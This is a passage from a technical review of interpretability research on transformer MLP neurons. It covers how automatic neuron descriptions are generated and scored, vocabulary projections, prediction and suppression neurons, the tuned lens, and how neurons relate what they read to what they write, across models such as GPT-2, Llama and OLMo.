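1. Run the model under study over a large body of text, and keep the passages on which the neuron is most active.
2. Show these passages to a second model, the explainer, with the activations marked. It writes a short description, such as "days of the week".
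3. Give the description to another model, the simulator, together with passages the explainer hasn't seen. It predicts the neuron's activation on each token, usually on a scale from 0 to 10.
4. Compute the correlation between the predicted and the real activations. A score of 1 means they rise and fall together exactly, and a score of 0 means there is no linear relation between them.

The square of a correlation is the share of variance that the predictions account for after the best possible rescaling. A score of 0.8 therefore corresponds to 64% of the variance on the test passages, and a score of 0.4 to 16%.

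OpenAI reported descriptions scoring at least 0.8 for just over 1,000 of GPT-2 XL's 307,200 neurons, or about 0.3%. The average score was 0.151, and OpenAI said the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. The method did worse on larger models, which the team thought might be because later layers are harder to explain.

Low scores are partly due to the explainer. Human descriptions were better than GPT-4's, and scores rose when the team used a more capable explainer or asked GPT-4 to revise a description after thinking of counterexamples. A low score therefore shows that one description failed, and a better one may exist.

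*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation Transluce, describes all 458,752 neurons of Llama 3.1 8B. It gives separate descriptions for positive and negative activations, which matters for gated neurons, and each description is the best of 25 candidates. For one neuron in the last layer, "specific terms related to technical information" scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "CAB" scored 0.86.

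On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions had an average correlation score of 0.61, against 0.55 for those by a human expert who spent about 3.6 minutes on each neuron. Those scores come from a simulator that the team had trained on descriptions of the same kind. With an ordinary language model as the simulator, the same descriptions averaged 0.38 and 0.34. For the automatic descriptions, this is the difference between 37% and 14% of the variance. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a trained simulator may learn links between wording and activations that a human reader wouldn't see, so the lower scores are probably the better guide to what a person would learn from the descriptions.

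The scores fell from layer 1 to layer 11, about a third of the way through the model, and then rose, which differs from the pattern OpenAI's results suggested. In some layers, including the last two, the scores clustered around two values, so an average doesn't show the split between neurons that are easy to describe and those that are not.

### Several descriptions per neuron

More recent methods allow several descriptions per neuron. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to list everything that might explain a neuron's strong activations, split the list into single conditions, and group similar conditions into concepts. It then revises each concept's description about five times, using the description's score as feedback, which raised scores by 0.05 to 0.10.

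| Model | Layers tested | Average score in each layer | Concepts per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5, 10, 20, 31 | 0.51, 0.39, 0.52, 0.41 | 4.5–5.5 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.66, 0.62, 0.62, 0.55 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5, 9, 18, 25 | 0.59, 0.57, 0.56, 0.57 | 2.3–2.4 |

Llama's low score at layer 10 matches the dip that Transluce found, but its low score in the last layer doesn't match Transluce's rise. Qwen's scores hardly change with depth. These results give no sign that deeper neurons are generally harder to describe by their inputs.

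Even with several descriptions per neuron, most of these scores are between 0.4 and 0.65. They may also be too high, because the method tunes each description to the passages in its own group. The number of concepts depends partly on how finely the method groups conditions, so five is not an exact count of what a Llama neuron represents.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (2025) describes a similar method that always divides a neuron's passages into five groups. One test case was a neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 XL that OpenAI's project had labelled as possibly monosemantic. Its five groups included quantities, personal experiences, and uses of "a" and "an".

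The PRISM team tested its descriptions by having a language model write new text to fit each one, then measuring how often this text activated the neuron more than unrelated text did. Chance gives 0.5. In GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions scored 0.85 on average, while the average over all five was 0.65. The best of five descriptions taken from other neurons also scored 0.65. Picking the best of several descriptions raises the score even when all of them are wrong, so the 0.85 should be compared with the 0.65 for mismatched descriptions, not with 0.5.

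### Why the strongest examples mislead

Almost all of these methods start from the passages that activate a neuron most, which makes polysemantic neurons look simpler than they are.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on chess terms, 4 on Welsh place names, tax law and recipes, and 0 on everything else. Chess terms make up one token in 100,000, and each of the other three topics makes up one in 10,000. In 100 million tokens, the neuron is active on 1,000 chess terms and 30,000 other tokens. Its 20 strongest examples are all about chess, so a rater would reasonably call it a chess neuron. But chess terms are only 3% of the tokens that activate it, and a prediction of 10 on chess terms and 0 elsewhere explains about 17% of the variance in its activation.

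The usual score would rarely show that the description "chess terms" omits the neuron's other three topics. Transluce tests each description on 20 strongly activating passages and 5 random ones, each with about 65 tokens of ordinary text. The strongly activating passages are about chess, and there is only about a 9% chance that the random ones contain any of the other three topics, so "chess terms" would usually score close to 1.

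After publication, Elhage and colleagues added a note saying they had become more pessimistic about their measure. They had hoped that a neuron with one meaning at its strongest activations would usually have one meaning overall, but further experiments made them doubt it. The 35% is therefore best read as the share of neurons whose strongest activations have an obvious theme. The Transluce team found "bible" neurons that were active on non-biblical text, and found that some neurons that strongly influenced a particular output were active at levels below the range their descriptions covered.

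### Testing descriptions on new text

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested the best of OpenAI's descriptions. About 1,700 neurons, or 0.6% of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, had a score of at least 0.8, and the team sampled 300 of them. For each one, GPT-3.5 wrote sentences containing words that fit the description. The team also searched a large corpus for text that activated the neuron and checked whether it fit the description.

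On average, the neurons were active on 64% of the words that fitted their descriptions, and only 50% of the words that activated them fitted those descriptions. The neuron labelled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another, and it was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. Another, labelled "color-related words", was active on "violet" and "pink" but not on "magenta".

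A description can have both a high score and a high error rate because the score rarely tests for false positives. Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000", but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's test used five strongly activating passages, which would all contain "2000", and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the test has about a 0.5% chance of catching the mistake.

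Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, so a description that was right about a neuron's strong activations could still fail because of weak ones. This probably lowers the 50% figure in particular, but it doesn't explain why the "days of the week" neuron misses Thursday.

Simple error counts can mislead as well. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) gives the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. "Animal" scores as well as "pet" if we measure only the share of the neuron's activations that the description covers, and "dog" scores as well as "pet" if we measure only the share of the things described that activate the neuron. A test must measure both to identify the right description. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), a survey of the field, researchers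 are moving from correlation alone to combinations of tests, including tests of causal effect.

Huang and colleagues also ran a causal test, in which they replaced a neuron's activation on one prompt with its activation on another. For example, the model completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. If a neuron represents the year, giving it the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They ran the test for numbers, verbs, times and places, which cover 27% of all the descriptions, and replaced the activations of groups of neurons as well as single ones.

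In most tasks, neurons chosen by their GPT-4 descriptions had about as much effect as neurons chosen at random. Only the descriptions about numbers did better. Neurons chosen because their activations tracked the concept in the test sentences had far more effect. In the first layer, the best 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect of the whole layer. So some neurons that matter do respond to a readable property of the input, but GPT-4's descriptions were a poor way to find them.

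The team never found a task in which changing one neuron was enough. This isn't surprising with 6,400 neurons per layer, and it doesn't show that single-neuron descriptions are false. A neuron can respond to years and still contribute only slightly to the answer, so knowing what activates a neuron tells us little about how much the model depends on it.

### Reading neurons from their weights

Researchers who start from example texts can mistake a pattern in the dataset for a property of the neuron. One way to avoid this is to work out from the weights what a neuron must respond to. Gibson (2025) does this for the first layer of GPT-2 small in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*.

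The difficulty is that neurons get information about the surrounding text through attention. The weight a head puts on token i is

exp(s(i)) / [exp(s(1)) + … + exp(s(n))],

where s(i) is the head's score for that token. The denominator depends on every token at once, so we can't normally say how much one word contributes without knowing all the others. But some heads spread their attention widely and don't have strong preferences between tokens. For these heads, the denominator is an average over many words and changes little from one text to another. Gibson measures it on a single "calibration text" and then treats it as fixed. What remains is a simple sum:

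input to the neuron from the surrounding text ≈ Σ p(i) × c(token i),

where p(i) depends only on position and c is a fixed contribution for each word in the vocabulary, which follows from the weights.

Sorting the vocabulary by c shows what kind of context a neuron responds to. For neuron 704, the words with the highest contributions include "favour", "centre", "BBC" and "Melbourne", and those with the lowest include "favor", "center", "Texas" and "baseball". The neuron distinguishes Commonwealth from American English. It wasn't active on the calibration text, so this pattern can't be an artifact of that text.

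Gibson reports finding hundreds of such neurons among the 3,072 in the layer. On 1,000 other texts, the approximate sum had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads involved. This is much higher than any of the scores for written descriptions, but it compares a table of about 50,000 numbers with part of the neuron's input, whereas those scores compare a short phrase with the neuron's activation. A label such as "Commonwealth English" would lose much of the table's detail.

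The method requires that the inputs to attention consist only of token and position embeddings, which is true only in the first layer. From the second layer on, the inputs also include the outputs of earlier neurons. Gibson leaves deeper layers to future work. Models with rotary position encoding, such as Llama, pose another difficulty even in the first layer, because a head may give more weight to one word than another at some distances and less at others.

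*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) expresses neurons' weights in terms of vocabulary tokens. This method is a possible candidate for deeper layers, since every neuron has weights. In one of the paper's tests, a language model is given a passage that strongly activates a neuron and chooses which of two descriptions fits the passage better. The instructions allow a description with several themes to win if any one of them fits, with no penalty for the rest. A win is therefore evidence that the description includes the right trigger for that passage, but the test, like OpenAI's scores, does not count false positives. However the descriptions are scored, a list of tokens will also leave out any direction that neurons use only to pass information to one another.

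## How many neurons can be described by the tokens they promote or suppress?

The output half of the endpoint claim is that a neuron's effect can be described by a set of tokens that it makes more or less likely. Vocabulary projection is the obvious test, because it gives a neuron's direct effect on every token's logit without any example texts. But even a random vector has a top token. If the vector's scores over GPT-2's 50,257 tokens follow a bell curve, its top token will be a little over four standard deviations above the average by chance. Researchers therefore need a way to tell a meaningful list of tokens from an accidental one.

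### Peaked and flat scores

One way is to read the top tokens and ask whether they have anything in common. Another is to look at the shape of all the scores. If z is a token's score, μ the average score and s the standard deviation, then

skew = average of ((z − μ) / s)³

kurtosis = average of ((z − μ) / s)⁴

Kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme scores because it uses the fourth power of each score's distance from the mean. The sign of the skew shows whether those extreme scores are high or low.

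Suppose the vocabulary has 100 tokens, and a neuron's output vector scores 5 on two of them and 0 on the rest. The average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.7, so the two tokens are 7 standard deviations above the average and the others are one seventh of a standard deviation below it. The kurtosis is 0.02 × 7⁴ + 0.98 × (1/7)⁴, or about 48. If the scores followed a bell curve with the same standard deviation, the kurtosis would be 3 and the top token would score only about 1.8. All four neurons in this table have a standard deviation of 0.7:

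| Scores on 100 tokens | Skew | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|
| 5 on two tokens, 0 on the rest | 6.9 | 48 |
| −5 on two tokens, 0 on the rest | −6.9 | 48 |
| A bell curve | 0 | 3 |
| 0.7 on half the tokens, −0.7 on the other half | 0 | 1 |

A neuron with low kurtosis can still be easy to describe. In the last row, the first half could be all the tokens that begin with a space, which would give the neuron a simple description even though its kurtosis is lower than that of noise. A high kurtosis doesn't guarantee a description either, because the two tokens in the first row could be unrelated, such as "Dublin" and "spreadsheet". Some peaks are also artefacts of "glitch tokens", whose vectors have extreme lengths because the model barely learned them, and *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* had to exclude these tokens.

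Still, kurtosis picks out many neurons that people find readable. The same paper took neurons from Llama 2 7B and OLMo 7B that other researchers had linked to single concepts, and compared them with random neurons in the same layers. The typical concept neuron had a higher kurtosis than 90% of the random ones in Llama and 95% in OLMo. This check is partly circular, since the concept neurons already stand out by their vocabulary projections.

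### Neurons as memories

*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that an MLP layer works like a memory. Each neuron's reading vector is a key that matches a pattern in the text, and its output vector is a value that promotes the tokens likely to follow that pattern. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still presents this as one interpretation of MLP layers. If most neurons worked this way, the claim that interpretable inputs and outputs explain them would be close to correct.

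Geva's team tested the idea on a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. For each neuron, they found the text that activated it most and checked whether the next word in that text was also the top token of the neuron's output vector. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never matched. From layer 11 on, the match rate rose to 3.5%, compared with 0.0004% for random guessing.

The test is strict, because a neuron that is active only before digits and promotes all ten digits equally would pass only about one time in ten. The team also tried a more lenient test on the 100 neurons with the most confident output vectors, 97 of which were in layers 11 to 16. For 46 of the 100, at least one of the 50 most activating texts continued with the neuron's top token. The share of texts that did so varied widely among these 46 neurons. It was 92% for a neuron whose top token was "part", which was active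 on phrases like "owing in large", but only 4% for a neuron whose top token was "jail".

Exact matches miss neurons that promote a whole group of related words. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) looked for such neurons by asking graduate students to find patterns shared by at least four of each output vector's top 30 tokens. One GPT-2 neuron's top tokens included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "sushi". The students looked at ten neurons per layer in GPT-2 small and in the Wikipedia model, as well as random vectors with the same average and spread.

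| Model | Top tokens that fit a pattern, real neurons | Top tokens that fit a pattern, random vectors | Range across layers, real neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 37% | 16% | 20–65% |
| Wikipedia model | 55% | 23% | 40–70% |

These figures are shares of tokens, not of neurons. In GPT-2 small, an average of about 11 of a neuron's top 30 tokens fit a pattern, compared with about 5 for a random vector. So the students found patterns in noise fairly often, and in GPT-2's least readable layers the real neurons scored only slightly above the random average. But the team thinks the students also missed many real patterns, because lists of rare words and word fragments are hard to interpret without context. The students saw only the top tokens, so a neuron that mainly suppresses tokens would have looked meaningless.

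At least some of these labels predict how a neuron affects the model's output. The team picked ten GPT-2 neurons that promote words such as "safe" and "thank", and held their activations high. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic completions fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, although the model also became somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text.

A layer's combined output may be hard to read even when each neuron's list of tokens is readable. Suppose one neuron adds 3 to the score of "cat" and 2 to "pet", and another adds 3 to "dog" and 2 to "pet". Together they favour "pet", which is neither neuron's top token. In the Wikipedia model, hundreds of neurons per layer are active at once, and the layer's top token differed from that of every neuron in at least 68% of cases. The students also found fewer patterns in the combined outputs. When punctuation and very common words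 were left out, only 12% of the top tokens fitted a pattern in GPT-2 small and 20% in the Wikipedia model.

### The " an" neuron

One of the clearest cases of a neuron with a readable output came from an interpretability hackathon. The participants wanted to know how GPT-2 large chooses between " a" and " an", which depends on a word the model hasn't produced yet. They wrote a prompt about picking an apple, after which the model gave " an" a probability of 64%, and a version about a lemon, after which " a" was more likely than " an". Then they ran the lemon version repeatedly, each time setting one neuron to its activation from the apple version.

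Changing only neuron 892 in layer 31 restored 50% of the difference between the two logits. Changing all the neurons in that layer restored 49%, so the others had almost no net effect. The neuron's output vector has a far larger dot product with " an" than with almost any other token, and the exceptions are variants such as " An" and "an". On about 10 million tokens of varied text, " an" was the model's top prediction more often when the neuron was more active, and always at the highest activations.

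This is unusually good evidence, because the output vector, the intervention and the activations on ordinary text all agree. But the intervention covered only one pair of prompts, and other neurons also promote " an", though less strongly. A similar neuron for " though" also promotes " however", so its activation is a poor guide to whether the model will predict " though". The team then searched for neurons and tokens that line up closely with each other and with little else. In the five best pairs, the neuron's activation tracked the prediction of its token. These pairs show that such neurons exist, but GPT-2 large has 184,320 neurons, so we can infer little about how common they are.

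### Prediction, suppression and partition neurons

Gurnee and colleagues looked for readable neurons more systematically. They suspected that a neuron that appears again when someone retrains the model from different random starting weights is more likely to have a clear meaning. To find such neurons, they compared five versions of GPT-2:

1. For each neuron in one version, they computed the correlation between its activation and that of every neuron in another version, over 100 million tokens, and kept the highest value.
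2. They averaged these values over the other four versions.
3. They repeated the calculation after randomly mixing the neurons within each layer of the other versions, and subtracted the result. This removes the similarity that would exist even if individual neurons had no special role.

They called a neuron universal if the remaining correlation was above 0.5. For example, a neuron qualifies if its best matches average 0.8, against 0.2 after mixing, because the remaining correlation is 0.6. In GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3%) qualified, as did about 1.3% in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 small. The team says it had no principled reason to set the threshold at 0.5. A neuron that appears in only one version may also still be readable, so these percentages aren't estimates of how many neurons people can describe.

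The universal neurons did usually have clear meanings. In the first two layers, many respond to a single word or word fragment. In the later layers, almost all have one of the following effects on the vocabulary:

- **Prediction neurons** raise the logits of a related set of tokens and leave most others roughly unchanged. Their scores have high kurtosis and positive skew. One promotes whole numbers from 1700 to 2050, which are mostly years.
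- **Suppression neurons** lower the logits of a related set of tokens. Their scores have high kurtosis and negative skew. One suppresses tokens that contain an opening parenthesis.
- **Partition neurons** raise one large part of the vocabulary and lower the rest, so their scores have high variance. One raises tokens that begin with a space and lowers those that don't.

The team then calculated the skew and kurtosis of every neuron in GPT-2 medium, not just the universal ones. Prediction neurons become common about halfway through the model and keep increasing until near the end, where suppression neurons suddenly outnumber them. Five Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters show largely the same pattern.

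A suppression neuron that makes years less likely is active much more often when the next token is a year than when it isn't. Gurnee's team thinks such neurons become active when a year is plausible but not certain, and that the model combines many prediction and suppression neurons to get a well-calibrated probability. "Suppresses years" correctly describes this neuron's direct effect, but someone who had only that description would probably guess wrong about when it is active.

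*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) compared checkpoints from the same training runs and found that universal neurons in the middle layers stopped being universal more often than those in the early and especially the late layers.

### How many in newer models?

*The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs* (2024) applied the same definitions to 11 models. Prediction neurons again appeared around the middle of the network and became more common in later layers, until suppression neurons overtook them. In Microsoft's Phi models, nearly 15% of the neurons in a layer were prediction neurons and 25% were suppression neurons. Even at those rates, about 60% of the neurons belonged to neither group.

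Training creates this pattern. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* reports that in OLMo 2 7B, a typical neuron's scores start out close to a bell curve. Their kurtosis rises sharply early in training and ends up highest in layers 15 to 20 and in the final layers.

Looped models run the same block of layers several times, and many finish with a few layers, called the coda, that run only once. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) found that prediction and suppression neurons tend to be in the coda, although the looped model Ouro has them in its repeated block. This is roughly what one would expect if these neurons work on the final prediction, since a repeated block's output usually has to serve as input for another pass.

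In 2025, one researcher scored each neuron in Llama-3.2-1B, a 16-layer model, by its largest absolute dot product with any token. Of the first 20 neurons in layer 13, four scored 0.19 or more, and each lined up with variants of a single word or fragment ("coming", "St", "det" and "for"). A fifth scored 0.16 and lined up with word endings such as "es" and "ums". The other 15 scored 0.11 or less, and their top tokens were mostly unrelated to each other, such as "hazi", "unders" and "Lak". Five out of 20 is a very rough estimate for one late layer, and most of the model's strongly aligned neurons are in later layers.

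The score can also miss readable neurons. One of the 15 low-scoring neurons had "disconnected", "connection", "connect" and "disconnect" among its top five tokens. Comparing neurons by dot product is also a problem in gated models like Llama, because halving a neuron's linear reading vector and doubling its output vector doubles the neuron's score without changing the model's behaviour. Kurtosis avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on the length of the output vector.

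### What does a flat projection mean?

In most models, many neurons in the early and middle layers have no readable list of tokens that they promote or suppress. One explanation is that these neurons only pass intermediate quantities to later layers. Another is that they promote tokens, but in coordinates that the unembedding matrix can't decode. Geva's team suggested in 2020 that the lower layers might use a different space from the upper ones. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, likewise warns that the logit lens assumes a format that middle layers may not use.

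These explanations overlap. Apart from normalisation, vocabulary projection correctly describes the direct effects of neurons in every layer, so a neuron with a flat projection has no direct effect focused on particular tokens. The "wrong coordinates" explanation can therefore be true only if later layers convert what the neuron wrote.

Whether a list of tokens describes a neuron well can depend on how later layers convert its output. If a neuron writes to a direction that later layers always turn into a higher logit for "Dublin", whatever the text is about, then "promotes 'Dublin'" would be a good description, even though the projection doesn't show it. Such a neuron would fit the endpoint claim. If the direction instead stands for Ireland, later layers might turn it into "Dublin" when the question is about the capital and "euro" when it is about the currency. The neuron's effect would then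 depend on what else is in the residual stream, so no fixed list of tokens would describe it well, and this would count against the endpoint claim.

A flat projection can also hide several peaked ones. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* searches for vectors that are close to a neuron's own but whose projections have much higher kurtosis. After finding one, it masks the tokens found and searches again, up to 50 times, and it calls the resulting vectors vocabulary channels. The output vector of one neuron in Llama 3.1 8B has separate channels for "follow", "orders" and "submission". In a test on the gate vectors of 20 neurons in Gemma 2 2B, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the ordinary projection.

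The channels need independent support because a search that rewards peaks tends to find peaks. The team removed one channel at a time from a neuron's output vector and had the model put the remaining vector into words. Tokens from the removed channel became 87–90% less frequent, while tokens from other channels became slightly more frequent. This is partly expected, since removing a direction also removes the tokens closest to it. The result shows that the channels are separable, but not that the model relies on them when it predicts text.

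### What a trained decoder can settle

Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, tried to correct for the change of coordinates. For each layer, they trained a matrix A and a constant vector b to convert the residual stream r before decoding it:

tuned lens(r) = logit lens(A r + b)

Training leaves the model unchanged and adjusts A and b to make the decoded probabilities as close as possible to the model's final prediction.

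Their results leave little doubt that the plain logit lens is often a poor decoder. In GPT-Neo-2.7B it gave no sensible predictions before layer 21, while the tuned lens did. In most layers of that model, the logit lens also favoured certain tokens regardless of the text, and its average prediction differed from the model's final average by 4 to 5 bits. By comparison, the average predictions of two Pythia models of different sizes differed by only 0.0068 bits. A correction trained for one layer usually worked well on nearby layers too, which suggests that the coordinates change gradually with depth.

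The tuned lens's predictions also depend on some of the same directions in the residual stream as the model's output. The team found the directions in layer 18 of Pythia 410M that most affected the lens's prediction, then erased them one by one from the model's residual stream. Directions with a larger effect on the lens also tended to have a larger effect on the model, with a rank correlation of 0.89. In another test, on Pythia 160M, changes in the lens's prediction matched changes in the model's output less well in earlier layers, where a better decoder would be most useful.

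These experiments show that a middle layer's residual stream often contains a usable guess at the next token, but not that individual neurons in that layer promote tokens. One could pass a neuron's output vector through A and then the unembedding matrix, but a readable result would be ambiguous, because it could reflect the effect of later neurons that A has learned to reproduce. In the first section's example, one neuron writes (0, 0, 0, 3), which no token uses, and a later neuron turns this into a higher logit for "Dublin". Because A is fitted to the final prediction, it can learn to copy the fourth coordinate into the third. The projection would then return "Dublin", even though the first neuron has no direct effect on that token.

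If later layers turn the same neuron output into "Dublin" in some texts and "euro" in others, a single matrix can at best learn a compromise, such as raising both a little. The resulting list would be readable but wouldn't show what determines which one later layers promote. A list in which no tokens stand out would also be ambiguous, because the lens is trained only to predict the next token at the current position, and its training doesn't reward preserving information that an attention head will carry to a later word.

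The correction doesn't always make a middle layer easier to read, either. *LatentLens* (2026) found that in language models that take in images, the tuned lens made the vectors for image patches no more interpretable than the logit lens did. Image patches differ from words in many ways, but this result is consistent with the idea that some intermediate vectors may have no good translation into next-token predictions.

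## Does knowing what a neuron reads and what it writes explain it?

A list of activating texts describes a neuron's input and a list of promoted tokens describes its output, but neither list shows how the two are related. A neuron that responds to "review" by promoting it has a different function from one that responds by suppressing it. Gerstner and Schütze looked for such relations in the weights of 12 models with gated neurons, including versions of Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo.

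Their measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|),

where |a| is the length of a. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

### Six classes of neuron

Gerstner and Schütze compare a neuron's output vector v with its gate vector g and its linear reading vector w. They treat a cosine as clearly different from zero if it is above 0.5 or below −0.5. The sign of cos(g, v) doesn't matter, because reversing both w and v flips that sign without changing what the neuron does. This leaves six classes of neurons. The percentages below come from their counts for OLMo-7B, which has 352,256 neurons in 32 layers.

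| Class | cos(w, v) | cos(g, v), ignoring its sign | Share of neurons in OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.07% |
| Conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | 34.7% |
| Depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | 0.2% |
| Conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | 3.5% |
| Proportional change | −0.5 to 0.5 | above 0.5 | 6.8% |
| Orthogonal output | −0.5 to 0.5 | below 0.5 | 54.6% |

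The hypothetical neuron from the first section has a gate vector that stands for "a verb comes next" and a linear reading vector that stands for "review". If its output vector also stands for "review", it is a conditional enrichment neuron. When a verb is expected next, it strengthens the "review" signal already in the residual stream, whether that signal is positive or negative. If its output vector points the opposite way, it is a conditional depletion neuron and weakens that signal under the same condition. In plain enrichment and depletion neurons, the gate vector lies along the same line as the other two vectors, so there is no separate condition about verbs.

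A proportional change neuron would have the roles reversed, with "review" as its gate and output vectors and "a verb comes next" as its linear reading vector. When the stream points towards "review", this neuron adds "review" if a verb is likely and subtracts it if one is unlikely. An orthogonal output neuron writes in a direction unlike either of the two it reads.

In Llama-3.2-3B, which Gerstner and Schütze present as typical, 25% of neurons write along a direction they read (the first five classes). The share reaches about half in layers 7 to 11 of 28, and more than 80% of these neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. In the late layers, few neurons write along a direction they read, and those that do are often proportional change or depletion neurons. In all 12 models, the median cos(w, v) is positive in the early layers and negative at the end.

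Class sizes vary a lot between models. In OLMo-7B, 45% of neurons write along a direction they read. In Yi-6B, conditional enrichment neurons make up 68% of the first layer, are almost absent from the next layers, and reappear in layers 11 to 17. Non-gated models differ even more. In GPT-2, for example, depletion neurons are mostly in the earlier layers.

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that enrichment in the early-middle layers adds related information about a concept, and that depletion in the late layers removes information that isn't needed for the prediction. They had not yet tested this with ablations.

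### How much of the output is new?

The cut-off of 0.5 makes neurons look less connected to what they read than they are. The cosine of two random directions in d dimensions averages 0, with a standard deviation of 1/√d, which is about 0.018 for the 3,072-dimensional residual stream of Llama-3.2-3B. A neuron with a cosine of 0.3 is about 17 standard deviations above the mean, yet it counts as an orthogonal output neuron. Such neurons seem to be common. When Gerstner and Schütze plotted every neuron by its cosines, they found no cluster around zero, and the neurons classed as orthogonal often belonged to clusters clearly above or below zero.

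Comparing with random directions, however, makes a cosine of 0.3 look more unusual than it is, because trained vectors don't spread evenly over the whole space. If they effectively used only 300 dimensions, the standard deviation of the cosine would be 0.058, and 0.3 would be about five standard deviations from zero.

A fairer comparison keeps the trained vectors and changes only how they are paired. In *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs*, Oh, Ahn and Yu (2026) did this with non-gated models they had trained themselves, shuffling the output vectors among the neurons within a layer. They then measured how strongly the layer's outputs aligned, positively or negatively, with the directions its neurons respond to. Every trained model scored higher than all of its shuffled versions, while untrained models scored within the range of their shuffled versions.

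They also shuffled the output vectors among neurons partway through training, then continued training. The output vectors rotated to fit their new reading vectors, which barely moved. When the shuffle came early enough, the loss recovered fully, even though the output vectors ended at a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with those of a model trained without the shuffle. So training ties what a neuron writes to what it reads, but more than one arrangement works equally well.

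The same arithmetic is also evidence against the idea that these neurons only pass signals along. If the cosine between a neuron's output vector and its reading vector is c, a share of 1 − c² of the output's squared length lies outside the reading direction. That share is 75% at the cut-off of 0.5 and still 36% at 0.8, and Gerstner and Schütze almost never found cosines close to 1. An enrichment neuron therefore usually adds something that its reading vector doesn't contain. They give the example of a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin". The vectors for those two words could be similar without being the same.

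Squared length only roughly measures how much a neuron contributes, because later layers may not use everything it adds. A neuron with a low cosine may also not be transforming anything, since it could copy a quantity unchanged into a new direction. But if most neurons in the middle of a model only amplified what was already there, their cosines would be much closer to 1 than they are.

### A neuron for "review" and a neuron for "there"

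Gerstner and Schütze examined one neuron from each class in OLMo-7B. The gate, linear reading and output vectors of their enrichment neuron, in layer 28, all point towards "review" and its variants. The output vector has a cosine of 0.71 with the linear reading vector and 0.50 with the gate vector. The neuron activated most strongly on a line break after an e-book's description, where the next word was "Reviews".

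A short description in words from the vocabulary fits this neuron's input and output well. When the stream already leans towards "review", the neuron pushes it further that way. But its input is an intermediate quantity, a prediction that earlier layers have already made, and the description doesn't explain how those layers got from text describing an e-book to "review". By the cosines that Gerstner and Schütze report, the neuron's two reading vectors together account for only about 52% of its output vector's squared length, so it also writes in directions that it doesn't read.

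Their orthogonal output neuron, in layer 29, promotes "there". Its gate vector responds positively to "here" and "therein" and negatively to "there", and its linear reading vector responds positively to "here" and "in". The neuron activated most strongly on "here or", which was followed by "there". The two reading vectors are almost at right angles, with a cosine of −0.03, although both seem to detect whether a word for a place fits.

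Gerstner and Schütze call this *double checking*. It is possible because two vectors at right angles can both be similar to a third. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) have a cosine of 0, but each has a cosine of 0.71 with (1, 1). If (1, 1) stands for a concept, a neuron can use the other two as separate tests for it.

Reading two directions makes the neuron more selective than reading one. Suppose both reading vectors are (1, 0) and the stream is (2, 0). The gate gives Swish(2), or about 1.76, and multiplying by the linear reading of 2 gives an activation of about 3.5. If the linear reading vector is (0, 1) instead, the linear reading is 0, so the activation is 0. A stream of (2, 2) gives about 3.5 again, because both readings are 2. When the two directions are at right angles, the neuron can be strongly and positively active on only a quarter of the plane, compared with half when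 they are the same.

In all 12 models, most neurons have gate and linear reading vectors that are nearly at right angles to each other. Double checking may be one reason, but a neuron that combines two unrelated conditions would produce the same angle. Someone would have to interpret both vectors to tell the two cases apart.

The "there" neuron also shows how much the class names depend on the cut-off. It is classed as orthogonal output, but it plainly writes something related to what it reads. Its output vector has a cosine of −0.41 with its gate vector, which is 26 standard deviations from chance in OLMo-7B's 4,096 dimensions.

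Gerstner and Schütze warn that similar weights can represent different concepts, and dissimilar weights similar ones. They also say that their case studies could be criticized as cherry-picked. They chose six neurons that promote or suppress a clear set of tokens, usually picking the one in each class with the most sharply peaked vocabulary projection. All six are in the last four layers. Neurons in the middle of a model, or neurons with several meanings, may be much harder to describe.

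They also looked more briefly at some neurons in earlier layers. One in layer 4 is active on "Ireland". Its gate vector responds to words connected with Ireland and other Celtic nations, and its linear reading vector includes "Irish" and "Dublin" among many other tokens. Its output vector points away from "UK" and "London". It is a conditional enrichment neuron, but saying that it reads and writes "Ireland" would be a poor summary.

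### When the weights suggest the wrong behaviour

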